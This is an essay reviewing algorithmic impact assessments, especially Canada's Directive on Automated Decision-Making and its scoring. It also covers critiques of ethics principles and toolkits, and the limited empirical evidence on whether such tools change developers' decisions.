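The rent subsidy tool might, for example, score 92 points for risk. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction.

| Mitigation points | Score used | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 92 | 54% | III |
| 62 | 92 × 0.85 = 78.2 | 46% | II |

The government doesn't say what total the percentage is based on, but 169, the maximum risk score, is the only one that makes sense. If the 77 mitigation points counted too, the total would be 246, and even a system with every risk point would reach only 69%, too low for Level IV.

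A better answer about record-keeping might give the department its sixty-second point. Under the 2023 duties, the lower level would mean that the department no longer has to have a person make the final decision, provide training courses for its staff or get approval from its head. It would still need a peer reviewer and would still have to explain each refusal. Further safeguards would not lower the level again, since the deduction is the same for 77 points as for 62. A department with 61 points gets no more credit than one with none.

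For many systems, the deduction doesn't change the level. A system with 110 risk points still scores 55%, which is Level III, even with a perfect mitigation score. The deduction lowers a system from Level III to Level II only if it has roughly 86 to 99 risk points.

### What the scoring gains and loses

The main benefit is that duties increase with risk. If every system needed two outside experts and the Treasury Board's approval, departments would spend months on trivial cases and would have a strong reason to argue that their tools weren't decision systems. A fixed scale also lets departments see early what they will have to do, and gives outsiders a rating to dispute.

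The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system, completed under an earlier version of the questionnaire, show how light the duties can be. The system had 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it in Level I, so the department didn't need to arrange peer review or notify claimants. The system finds claims where a recalculation would change nothing. A mistake could presumably leave someone without a correction to her payments, so she might reasonably think she was owed notice. But she or her lawyer can at least find the rating and make that argument.

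The scoring loses a good deal of information by adding unlike things together. Data questions can contribute slightly more points than questions about impact on people. A system with every available point for impact and type of decision, but none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, where the 2023 text lets a system make decisions on its own. A real system would pick up some points in other areas, but it would need about 26 of them to reach Level III. A system that could cause someone to lose their home shouldn't need points from questions about security classification to get there.

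Safeguards have the same problem. The 37 questions that aren't about consultation are worth up to 67 points, or 87% of the maximum, so a department could earn the full deduction while scoring zero for consultation. The deduction also applies to the whole risk score, whichever risks the safeguards address. Protecting applicants' personal data is worthwhile, but it doesn't help a reliable payer whom the tool wrongly refuses.

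In the score's defense, it only sorts systems into four groups, and any sorting rule will have close cases. Departments also publish written answers that give more detail than the total. But a close case can depend on the department's own account of its safeguards, and the department benefits from a lower result.

Missing information can also lower the result, because staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but it can understate risks. If the rent subsidy team could not answer risk questions worth eight of its 92 points, it would record 84, or just under 50%, and move to Level II without adding a safeguard. A vendor could therefore improve the result by refusing to explain its model. Giving unknown risks the highest score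 would be safer and would give the department a reason to find the answers.

Peer review should catch some of this. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers begin by checking the answers against the documents and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has addressed them. However, Level I systems need no peer review, so a department can avoid it by understating its risks enough to be rated Level I. The department also chooses its reviewers, subject to rules on expertise and conflicts of interest. It must respond to their recommendations by making changes or explaining why it won't, but it only has to consider publishing that response.

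### What departments have done

By 2022, three years after the Directive took effect, departments had published five assessments. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* gives some innocent reasons for this. The rules applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and the pandemic had drawn staff away. The review also suggests that many institutions may not have known about the Directive. The possible penalties ranged from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action.

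Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that the number had risen to 22 by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. This may be because the process is working well there, because other departments have fewer systems that qualify, or because they aren't filling in the form.

It is hard to tell which, because nobody seems to have published a count of the systems that should have an assessment. In 2025 a Treasury Board official told The Canadian Press (carried by Global News) that there was no "full and complete list" of the government's uses of AI. The government released its first register that November, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed it. The register contained 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations.

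Comparing the 22 assessments with all 409 systems would be unfair to the departments. Only 39% of the systems were in production, while 44% were still in development, and the Directive doesn't apply to systems in test environments. Many of the rest summarise documents or search legal databases. Das and colleagues classed 86% as internal, but the Directive may still apply to internal systems, because a tool that only immigration officers see can help decide somebody's visa. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are", and suggests linking each register entry to its assessment, which would make missing assessments easy to see.

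To check compliance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) that a senior official sign a statement of compliance for each system before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of how to adapt NIST's framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply, so the number of assessments may have grown since Kaye counted them.

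The quality of the assessments varies too. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversees them, told Kaye that they had improved over five years but were not all equally good. IT departments had often completed the early ones without colleagues who understood law or human rights. This limits the claim that process reaches people who are not ethicists. A computer scientist can answer a question about the impact on refugees, but her answer may not be very useful unless someone who knows about refugees helps her.

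The best evidence that assessments help is that they make information public. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, found that the immigration department had published an analysis by sex, age and other characteristics alongside its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. Lawyers had previously asked for such reports with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Kaye reports that the department's assessments are the main public source of information about these systems. This is a gain because lawyers can't challenge a sorting rule they don't know exists, but it depends on someone having the time and skill to read the published documents.

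There doesn't seem to be a public case in which an assessment led a department to change or abandon a system. Such cases may well have happened without becoming public. A department should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but the government asks it to publish only the later version. If the rent subsidy team found the dismissed eviction cases in its first assessment and removed them, the published version might describe only the corrected tool. If departments published both versions, outsiders could see what had changed and ask the team whether the questionnaire was the reason.

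## The case that neither reaches the causes of injustice

Even proof that an assessment had improved a tool would not satisfy some critics, because with a much better tenant score, forty people would still apply for each flat. The 200 applicants in the earlier example would be competing for five flats, and 160 of them would pay reliably. Landlords using an error-free score would still turn away 155 good tenants. If the other 40 would fall behind on rent mainly because their employers underpay them, landlords would refuse them more consistently with an error-free score than with a flawed one.

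These critics make two independent claims. The first is that principles and procedures improve the tool without changing the conditions that make it harmful. The second is that organisations tend to turn such rules into paperwork. A conscientious company could avoid the second problem and still do nothing about wages or the shortage of flats.

### What a perfect score would leave untouched

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness. It considers only the moment of decision, so a tool counts as fair if it judges everyone accurately by the same standard. The letting company would meet that test by cleaning up its eviction data and applying the 60-point line to everyone. Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, also considers why applicants differ and what happens to those who are refused. Green borrows the idea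 from legal and philosophical work on equality, which is concerned with lasting social hierarchies in which one group treats another as inferior.

Green's main example is the risk score that many American courts use when deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. Researchers disagree about which measure of fairness such a score should satisfy, and a perfectly accurate score would settle that dispute. But Green argues that past and present discrimination has put black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes. A perfectly accurate score would therefore rate more black defendants as high risk, and judges would jail more of them and could cite a fairness test to justify the decision.

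Green proposes a method with three steps, which would go roughly like this for the tenant score:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Do the differences between applicants reflect a social hierarchy, and does refusing people make it worse? If one group has more evictions because discrimination has left it with lower pay and smaller savings, and refusal pushes its members into worse housing, the answer to both is yes.
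2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. Before it, a city could pay for lawyers in eviction cases, so that fewer tenants acquire a record. After it, the city could guarantee the rent of low scorers, so that a score of 43 no longer costs anyone a home.
3. Only then consider whether an algorithm would help. The prediction that the company uses to refuse people could direct rent support to them instead. Some American states already use algorithms to speed up the clearing of criminal records, and a court could do the same for dismissed eviction cases.

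If the answer to both questions in the diagnosis is no, Green accepts that ordinary fairness testing is appropriate. Such testing would probably be enough for a tool that allocates parking spaces among existing tenants.

The letting company can't do most of this, however, because it doesn't fund lawyers or set wages. It has a flat to let on Monday and must choose among forty people. A score that ignores dismissed cases is better for that than one that counts them. Green's method suits a city council or a housing ministry better than a landlord, though the landlord could at least stop refusing people automatically.

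The alternatives are realistic, however. Green cites several American jurisdictions that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Designers of risk scores had assumed that a court could only release or detain defendants, and had argued about how to sort them. Green also argues that the scores make detention look legitimate and so hold back reform. This is harder to establish, because it would require comparing places that adopted scores with similar places that didn't, to see which later reduced detention.

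### What ethics statements and toolkits leave out

Principles could in theory lead a company to Green's questions, and the principle of autonomy did raise the possibility of a lottery for flats. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined whether prominent statements of principle encourage such questions in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019). They analysed seven statements from December 2015 to May 2018, coding each for its assumptions about what the ethical problems were and who should solve them. The sources included OpenAI, an industry partnership whose members included Google and Facebook, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes police weapons and body cameras.

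The statements scrutinised design decisions more than business decisions. They treated the arrival of AI as inevitable, so building it better was the only ethical course, and none offered not building it as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, drafted largely by human rights groups, came closest, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system when the risk of discrimination was too high. The statements also left most decisions to technical and legal experts and treated other people as those to be consulted or educated. Greene and colleagues found that an explicit commitment to social justice was often missing, and they worry that companies have adopted the critics' vocabulary without their aims.

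Seven statements chosen for their prominence can't show that principles must leave these things out, and some later documents include them. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, point out that NIST's framework includes a decision about whether to go ahead, and that UNESCO's ethical impact assessment covers whether using AI is justified. Canada's questionnaire also includes questions about the reasons for automation. But Ragnedda and Ruiu still find no clear statement of who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose. Most audits begin only after an organisation has chosen that purpose.

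Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding a "power test" to existing audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. In the case of the tenant score, the landlord defined the problem and the vendor controls the model. The landlord saves staff time, while a refused applicant spends her evenings disputing a court record. But a company can document all of this and change nothing. Ragnedda and Ruiu seem aware of this, since they also want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before it is deployed.

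*The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* (Hollanek, 2024) makes a similar criticism of process. "Toolkit" here covers everything from company guidelines to decks of cards for design workshops. Drawing on existing reviews, the paper argues that most toolkits reduce ethics to something too narrow to challenge the status quo. One omission, according to *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025), is that the tools often fail to prompt users to consider whether a project should happen at all.

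Toolkits are narrow partly because of who they are meant for. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, toolkits for engineers tend to present ethics as writing and meeting specifications, while toolkits for executives present it as a business risk and a way to stand out from competitors. An engineer with a specification can remove dismissed cases from the eviction data, but she has no place in it to propose that the company draw lots. Mühlhoff (2025) argues that work on bias ends up as "bug-fixing services to the industry" unless it confronts the profits companies make from these systems.

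Hollanek doesn't want to get rid of toolkits. Some of them draw on feminist theory or critical design and treat ethical questions as political ones, and Hollanek advises using the format without overselling it. Research by Worth and colleagues supports that modest view. They interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions about a data project, and concluded that it could help people with different perspectives on data talk to each other. Getting results still depended heavily on individuals. Seven of the 22 worked for the organisation that publishes the Canvas, and most were champions of it, so if anything the interviews are probably biased in the tool's favour.

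### How a duty turns into paperwork

Suppose a law told landlords to take "reasonable steps" to prevent discriminatory screening. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what employers did with vague duties like this under laws against job discrimination. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, summarises her account as a cycle of six stages. For the letting company, its main movement would be:

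1. The duty is ambiguous. Nobody knows what counts as a reasonable step, and lawmakers may have wanted it that way, because one detailed rule wouldn't suit every landlord.
2. The company designs its own response. It appoints a fairness officer, writes a policy and runs a training course. Managers discuss all this in terms they are used to, such as the risk of being sued. Edelman found that employers talked more about diversity than about discrimination, because it was easier to make a business case for diversity.
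3. A court accepts the response as evidence of compliance. A refused applicant sues, and the judge, looking for some sign of reasonable steps, finds an officer, a policy and a course. Whether the company stopped refusing people unfairly gets less attention.

By the end, landlords have in effect written the rule that governs them. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to control.

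Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor who builds on Edelman's work, found much the same in privacy law, where companies hollowed out procedures meant to protect people's rights. He also found that they took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because its effect on profits was clearer. A letting company with the same priorities might encrypt a tenant's eviction record but keep using it against her.

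Inspections don't necessarily help. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power describes how people who stop trusting those who do the work trust documents and expert checkers instead, and soon somebody has to check the experts too. Power calls this a "regress of mistrust". An auditor might confirm that the letting company has a signed assessment, and a regulator might confirm that the auditor was qualified, without either of them looking at the eviction data.

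Selbst expects the same result from impact assessments that private companies carry out. The rules have to be fairly open-ended, because only the developer knows the system well enough to say what might go wrong with it, and the company still has the same reasons to launch. American environmental law also shows that an honest assessment may change nothing. Congress wrote environmental goals into the 1969 act, but in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that would have given environmental concerns decisive weight. An agency must consider the damage but may then go ahead. Under a similar rule for housing, the company could state in a published assessment that its score would leave voucher holders homeless, then launch on schedule.

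The same behaviour also has a more optimistic reading. Selbst cites Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary risk management. If they are right, translating a social duty into business language may be why a company funds it. This works when the company's interests overlap with the public's. For example, a landlord who turns away reliable payers loses money if flats stand empty, but not if thirty-nine other people are waiting.

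### Who decides what counts as an impact

An assessment can also measure a proxy for harm and miss the harm itself. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the harms people suffer from impacts, the measures assessors use in their place. Environmental assessors estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, but the harm is a child's illness. Housing assessors might likewise measure a ten-point gap in selection rates when the harm is a family sleeping in a car.

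Assessors need measures to compare projects, but whoever picks the measures also picks the harms that the company must answer for. Metcalf and colleagues observe that American research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on the groups that employment discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability. Those groups don't include voucher holders or people with a dismissed court case.

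Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Facebook in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of helping to spread the hatred behind a campaign that drove some 650,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In 2018 a consultancy working with Facebook assessed the company's effects on human rights there. Under the right to security, its report listed the risk that Facebook would fail to find and remove accounts used to incite violence. Metcalf and colleagues say the report never mentioned the refugee crisis. It followed the accepted guidelines for such assessments, which concern rights in the abstract and don't require anyone to describe what happened to particular people.

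Facebook also decided what to do about the findings. Metcalf and colleagues think accountability requires a separate "forum" that can examine an organisation's account of itself and demand changes. A company that acts as its own forum can decide what counts as an impact and whether it has done enough. Metcalf and colleagues want specialists from several fields and the affected communities to help choose the measures, and hope these groups will reach a consensus. That seems optimistic for housing, where a landlord and a tenants' union may never agree on how much a refusal matters. Giving the forum power to overrule the landlord would probably help tenants more than seeking agreement.

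The consultancy's assessment of Myanmar had some effect, even though Facebook was answerable only to itself. Metcalf and colleagues say that the assessment, together with public pressure, led Facebook to remove pages and accounts linked to the military, including that of its commander-in-chief. The removals came too late for the people who had already fled.

### Records that outsiders can use

None of these critics predicts that procedures will never help. Edelman's cycle depends on a vague duty, an organisation free to interpret it, and a court willing to accept the result. If a law banned landlords from using dismissed eviction cases, and an inspector tested their scores with invented applicants, landlords would have much less room to interpret the law. Metcalf and colleagues say that rigorous assessment is possible, and Ragnedda and Ruiu call the existing mechanisms necessary.

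Selbst makes the best case for imperfect procedures. An impact assessment is meant to make developers think about harm early and to leave a record of what they decided and why. Selbst doubts that enforcement alone can make developers think early, since a company that doesn't care can complete the assessment without seriously considering harm. But the record can be useful even if many companies comply only in part. Regulators could compare records from twenty vendors, learn which remedies had worked, and write a more specific rule.

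Records also help in court. An American job applicant who sues over a discriminatory hiring tool may need to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory one. To do that, the applicant needs to know what the developer tried, which alternatives it rejected and why. Developers have little reason to record this unless they are required to. A rejected tenant suing the vendor of a screening score would face the same problem. In Canada, immigration lawyers have already learned from a published analysis how the government sorts visa applications, and the department's assessment didn't have to be perfect for them to do so.

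But the record has to be truthful, and someone outside the company has to be able to get it. Selbst expects secretive companies to resist publication, and thinks a regulator could learn from reports that stay confidential. Confidential reports may be enough for making policy, but they won't help the woman whose court case was dismissed unless the regulator acts for her or a judge orders disclosure. The company's lawyers will also want to keep a document vague if it could help her sue.

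Selbst also takes seriously the objection that legislators may act only once. If they pass a weak assessment law and consider the matter closed, the records may never lead to anything stronger. Selbst still thinks assessments are a reasonable second-best for most systems, but accepts that some, such as facial recognition, may need tougher measures immediately.

### What each position predicts

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
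|---|---|---|
| Principle-based ethics | People who reason from values notice problems that no list mentions, and sometimes reject a project altogether. | People trained to reason this way build the same systems as everyone else. |
| Process-based practice | Teams with required steps find and fix more problems than equally well-meaning teams without them, especially when an outsider checks. | Teams complete the steps and launch what they would have launched anyway. |
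| Neither reaches the causes | Under a vague duty that organisations interpret for themselves, paperwork grows and decisions stay the same. Even a sincere repair to a tool does little for the people affected if the policy behind it and the conditions around it stay the same. | Organisations under such duties often give up profitable systems, or repairs to a tool alone leave people clearly better off. |

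Critics who look for deeper causes need to say in advance what result would count against their view. Otherwise, they can call a checklist symbolic if it changes nothing and call the change superficial if it alters the tool. The last column is meant to prevent that. If removing dismissed cases from the score got a few hundred people into flats that would otherwise have stood empty, repairing the tool would have achieved a real gain, even if rents and wages hadn't changed. If the same flats just went to different applicants, the selection would be fairer, but as many people as before would be without a home.

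Some findings would fit more than one position. Supporters of process and followers of Edelman both expect a precise duty with an outside inspector to work better than a vague one, so evidence of that wouldn't decide between them. Edelman would predict that staff fill in a form without thinking, but people who favour principles have always said the same about checklists. A study of a team with time, money, expert advice and every intention of being fair would be more informative. If the team's system still treated people unjustly, bad faith or empty paperwork couldn't explain the result.

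## Whether these tools change what developers notice and decide

Most of what is known about these tools comes from asking the people who use them. Deng and colleagues sorted 161 studies of industry practice by method and found that 106 had used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, with some overlap. Only two had run controlled experiments, and the review doesn't say which two. To test whether a checklist helps a well-meaning team, a researcher would want an equally well-meaning team to build the same system without one, and companies seldom give researchers that access.

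The count slightly understates the evidence. The review covers only people who work on AI in industry, and its search ended in August 2025, so it leaves out experiments on students and on software developers in general, as well as anything newer. Even with those added, there are few studies, and nearly all of them examine whether people notice a problem. Only a few examine whether people decide differently.

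### Mostly tests of usability

Tool designers usually evaluate whether their tools are easy to use, rather than whether they change what developers notice and decide. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) chose 27 of 243 tools for variety, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides, and read 37 publications to see how those tools had been evaluated. Most of the publications reported on usability, and only four discussed effectiveness directly. Two of those four covered workshop guides, one used in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

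In a typical evaluation, a data scientist works alone with a toolkit and a public dataset, often American census data from 1994, and says aloud what she is thinking. This can show whether she reads the charts correctly (in one evaluation, almost half the participants couldn't), but not whether her manager would give her time to act on what she found. One study told participants to imagine they were their team's decision-maker and gave them a colleague's analysis to review. This made the task manageable, but it left out the colleague, who might have disagreed with the review.

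Berman and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions. An hour in a laboratory is a poor test of effectiveness because building an AI system involves colleagues, budgets and deadlines, which a laboratory session leaves out. It may still be a fair test of usability, since using software alone at a desk is much the same anywhere.

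Making a tool easier to use can work against its purpose. Designers often want their tools to fit into the way people already work, with little or no extra code, but the tools are needed because the usual way of working misses things. Engineers at the vendor of the tenant score would probably like a program that ran in ten minutes and gave them a green tick, but they might learn less from it than from an awkward one that made them open the eviction data.

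The 27 tools aren't a representative sample, and companies may have better evidence that they haven't published, but a landlord choosing a toolkit or a ministry thinking of requiring one can use only the published evidence. Berman and colleagues compare evaluating these tools with education research, where researchers run trials of new curricula even though pupils change classes and teachers go on strike. AI teams also change their tools and working methods constantly, which makes trials harder, but the education trials suggest they are still possible.

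### A code of ethics and a datasheet

One of the few experiments on decisions tested the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each ending in an ethical choice at work. They told some participants to consider the code when choosing and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect. Mittelstadt cited this experiment in arguing against relying on principles alone.

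This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a code will change what engineers do, but it has limits. A study of 168 people could miss a small effect. Choices in a story also have no real consequences for the people making them, so both groups may have readily picked the honest option, which would leave the code little room to improve their answers. And the experiment tested a brief instruction to consider the code, not a code that an employer had taught, discussed and enforced for years, which is the situation where Mittelstadt's other evidence suggested codes do some good.

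In one study, documentation helped people notice ethical issues, which is a weaker outcome than changing their decisions. A datasheet is a document that describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a machine-learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. Those eleven mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve.

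Unlike most of this literature, the study included a group that did the same task without the tool. But it had so few participants that one or two talkative people could affect the comparison, and it is easier to mention a problem to a researcher who is listening for problems than to a product manager. The participants also received a finished datasheet. At the vendor of the tenant score, somebody would first have to write that the eviction file includes cases the court dismissed. If the person who compiles the file doesn't know that, or doesn't think it worth including, the engineer won't learn it from the datasheet.

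The two experiments suggest, but only weakly, that a specific fact about the data people are working with influences them more than a general reminder to be ethical. That seems plausible, but the studies measured different things. People who read the code might have noticed more problems without choosing differently, while those who noticed more after reading the datasheet might still have used the data.

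### What students noticed after an impact assessment

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested the Canadian questionnaire in an 80-minute online class for 38 students on a university AI ethics course. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team completed either the Canadian assessment, Microsoft's or one from the US Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and half assessed the same technology as a tool for first-round job interviews. Students answered the same questions before and after.

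| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine-learning experts for addressing harm (out of 5) | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Afterwards, more students both named a problem and proposed a remedy. Some raised issues that nobody had listed at the start, including job losses and the need for records that an auditor could check.

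The averages are weak evidence. The study had no comparison group that discussed the product for 80 minutes without a form, so the discussion alone might have produced the same shift. The students knew they were in an ethics study, run in an ethics class, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call the numbers suggestive, a fair description of changes of a third of a point or less among 38 people.

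Comparing the forms gives more convincing evidence. Five students listed stereotyping among their main concerns after the exercise but not before, and all five had used the Microsoft form, which asks about it. Only the American form asked about effects on children under 18, and several students who used it later worried about children. General discussion or a wish to please the instructor would have affected all three groups alike, so the forms' questions most likely prompted these concerns.

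The questions on a form matter a good deal to what a team considers. A tenant-scoring questionnaire that asked about dismissed court cases would probably lead some teams to look at them. This also supports the old complaint that a checklist may make a team think harder about whatever it mentions but no harder about the rest. One student who used the Canadian form pointed out that nothing in it had made the team consider which groups the system might harm disproportionately.

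The students also found faults that would matter more outside a classroom. Some didn't understand how the Canadian form turned answers into points, and one wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". That student wanted clarity, but a department with 61 mitigation points, one short of a lower risk level, might use the same information to choose answers that gained it the missing point. Another student observed that many of the questions about safeguards covered only whether a procedure existed, and that an organisation could use its own procedure without meeting any standard for its contents.

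### Staff who think it doesn't apply to them

Students who choose a course on AI ethics already care about the subject, as do most people who volunteer to try a fairness tool. Companies often call such people "champions", and results from them may not carry over to everybody else. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks at people who are not champions.

Researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training modules. The data scientists mostly ignored these materials. One filled in only the part of a design template on data sources, which she needed for her own work, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. One team completed them after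 the work was done, to show its clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

The study covers one organisation, and the researchers worked from notes because they weren't allowed to record. But the observations are valuable because they show what people did when they had a template in front of them, which interviews with enthusiasts can't. Most of these data scientists never reached the first rung of the ladder. They skipped sections of the forms, so the forms could hardly help them notice problems there.

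Nahar and colleagues then tried to get such people interested. They built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about harm from the kind of product the practitioner works on. In one, an AI maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on it is left trapped for hours. The researchers call these stories "sticky" and designed them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. Evaluators rated 78% of them surprising, compared with 35% of stories that a model wrote from a simple prompt.

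In a study with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions, those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and came up with five times as many new categories of harm as those who read ordinary ones. These are large differences, but the ratios depend partly on how little people did with the ordinary stories. For example, an increase from one minute to ten would be tenfold, but ten minutes would still be a short assessment.

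The study compared vivid stories with bland ones, so it shows only that vivid stories get people to think of more harms. It doesn't show what people do with a longer list, which is a question for the next stage. I would also want to know which harms were on the list, because stories selected for being severe and surprising could draw attention away from dull problems such as the dismissed eviction cases, where a spreadsheet column counts court filings instead of judgments and a few hundred people lose their flats.

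### From noticing to deciding

The best evidence that a tool has changed a decision comes from Worth and colleagues' interviews with 22 users of the one-page Data Ethics Canvas. Two said that using the canvas had stopped a project by showing that it was too risky. Five said the discussion had shown them how to deal with their worries, so the project could go ahead. Others had added items to a risk register or written recommendations.

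If the two accounts are accurate, the Canvas reached the second rung at least twice, and stopping a project is about as large a decision as a team can make. But an organisation that uses an ethics worksheet may already have doubts about its project, and might have dropped it after any frank meeting. The five approvals are even harder to interpret. A team that used the tool well and found a real remedy would carry on, but so would one that only found a reassuring sentence to put in the file, and the two may sound alike in an interview.

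Many of the interviewees ran workshops for other organisations, and they often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results. Some weren't sure the workshop had even established next steps. None described a formal evaluation of whether the Canvas had led to change. Several thought one to three hours was too short, and one complained that the Canvas identifies a possible harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Worth and colleagues conclude that somebody with authority has to be involved, but many of these sessions aren't organised that way.

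Noticing a problem without the authority to fix it can be distressing. In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) observed a technical team in a large European city that had spent five years aligning its technology projects with its own manifesto on responsible data. The city had written its own ethics toolkit and was building it into everyday work, so this was close to a best case. The toolkit made difficult moral situations more visible, but it also left people anxious, frustrated and less sure who was responsible for what.

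Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, a term from psychology for the unease people feel when they doubt they can meet their moral obligations. Neither the toolkit's designers nor the city had planned for it. Researchers have studied moral stress for longer in nursing, where they have linked it to poorer care, to nurses avoiding morally difficult situations and to people leaving the profession. If engineers react in the same way, a tool could help them notice problems but make it harder to change what they decide. An engineer who reports the dismissed eviction cases, hears that the launch date is fixed and then has to work on the launch may prefer not to look so closely next time.

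That last step is a reasonable guess about AI teams. An ethnography of one city can show how the stress arose there, but not how common such stress is or whether the toolkit would have led to better decisions without it.

The table gives the highest rung on which each study offers evidence.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Finding | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 63 students, 105 developers | People not told to consider the code | No observed effect on choices in stories | Second, with no effect |
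| Boyd | 23 people doing a machine-learning task | People without a datasheet | Mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often | First |
| Johnson and Heidari | 38 students | The same students beforehand, and users of other forms | Raised concerns that their form had asked about | First |
| Nahar and colleagues, experiment | 29 practitioners | Readers of ordinary stories | Spent longer and listed more kinds of harm | First |
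| Nahar and colleagues, observation | Staff of one organisation | None | Skipped templates or completed them afterwards | None reached |
| Worth and colleagues | 22 users of the Canvas | None | Two said that it had stopped projects | Second, by their own account |
| Rattay and colleagues | A technical team in one city | None | Moral problems became more visible, and staff felt stress | First |

No study in the table compared versions of a deployed system or followed the people it affected, so the table has no evidence at the third or fourth rung.

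### What 3,214 completed checklists contain

Researchers in language technology have produced much more evidence about how people fill in forms. Authors who submit a paper to EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, must complete a checklist on responsible research. They answer its 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "No" is acceptable, but authors are supposed to explain it. In 2025 the conference published the checklists of its accepted papers, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Their most detailed results concern the 1,809 papers in the main track.

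Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about experiments and data than to questions about ethics and research participants. When asked whether they had discussed potential risks of their work, 53% did not answer "yes". Of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" across the checklist, 213 were blank and another 721 had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count all of these, about 45% of the total, as inadequate.

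Some completed checklists contain contradictions. An author might say that a paper neither used nor created any data or software, and then say that it documents them. The study's abstract says 6% of checklists have such contradictions, but its results report them for 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%, and for 18.1% of papers in the conference's second track. The higher figures are preferable because the study breaks the 15.5% down by section.

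Leaving a required explanation blank is a clear failure, and so is giving contradictory answers, although the conference could prevent most contradictions by turning off follow-up questions that no longer apply. Word count is a cruder measure of whether an explanation is adequate. One of the paper's own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license," answers the question but would count as inadequate because it is only eight words long.

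Most of the 53% presumably ticked "not applicable", since Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 explanations for a "no" to that question, about 12% of main-track papers. "Not applicable" would be an alarming answer for a paper on surveillance, but it may be fair, or at least understandable, for one on a faster way to split sentences into words. Jinnath and Zhao's description of these authors as dismissing the risks of their work may therefore be too strong. The question also asks only whether authors discussed risks in the paper, so some who didn't may still have thought about them. Some authors who answered "yes" hadn't discussed risks either, and pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

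Authors may also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to conferences in the field, which found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. An author who hears about this pattern could easily conclude that "yes" is the safer answer, though the pattern may arise because careful researchers write better papers and can truthfully answer "yes" more often.

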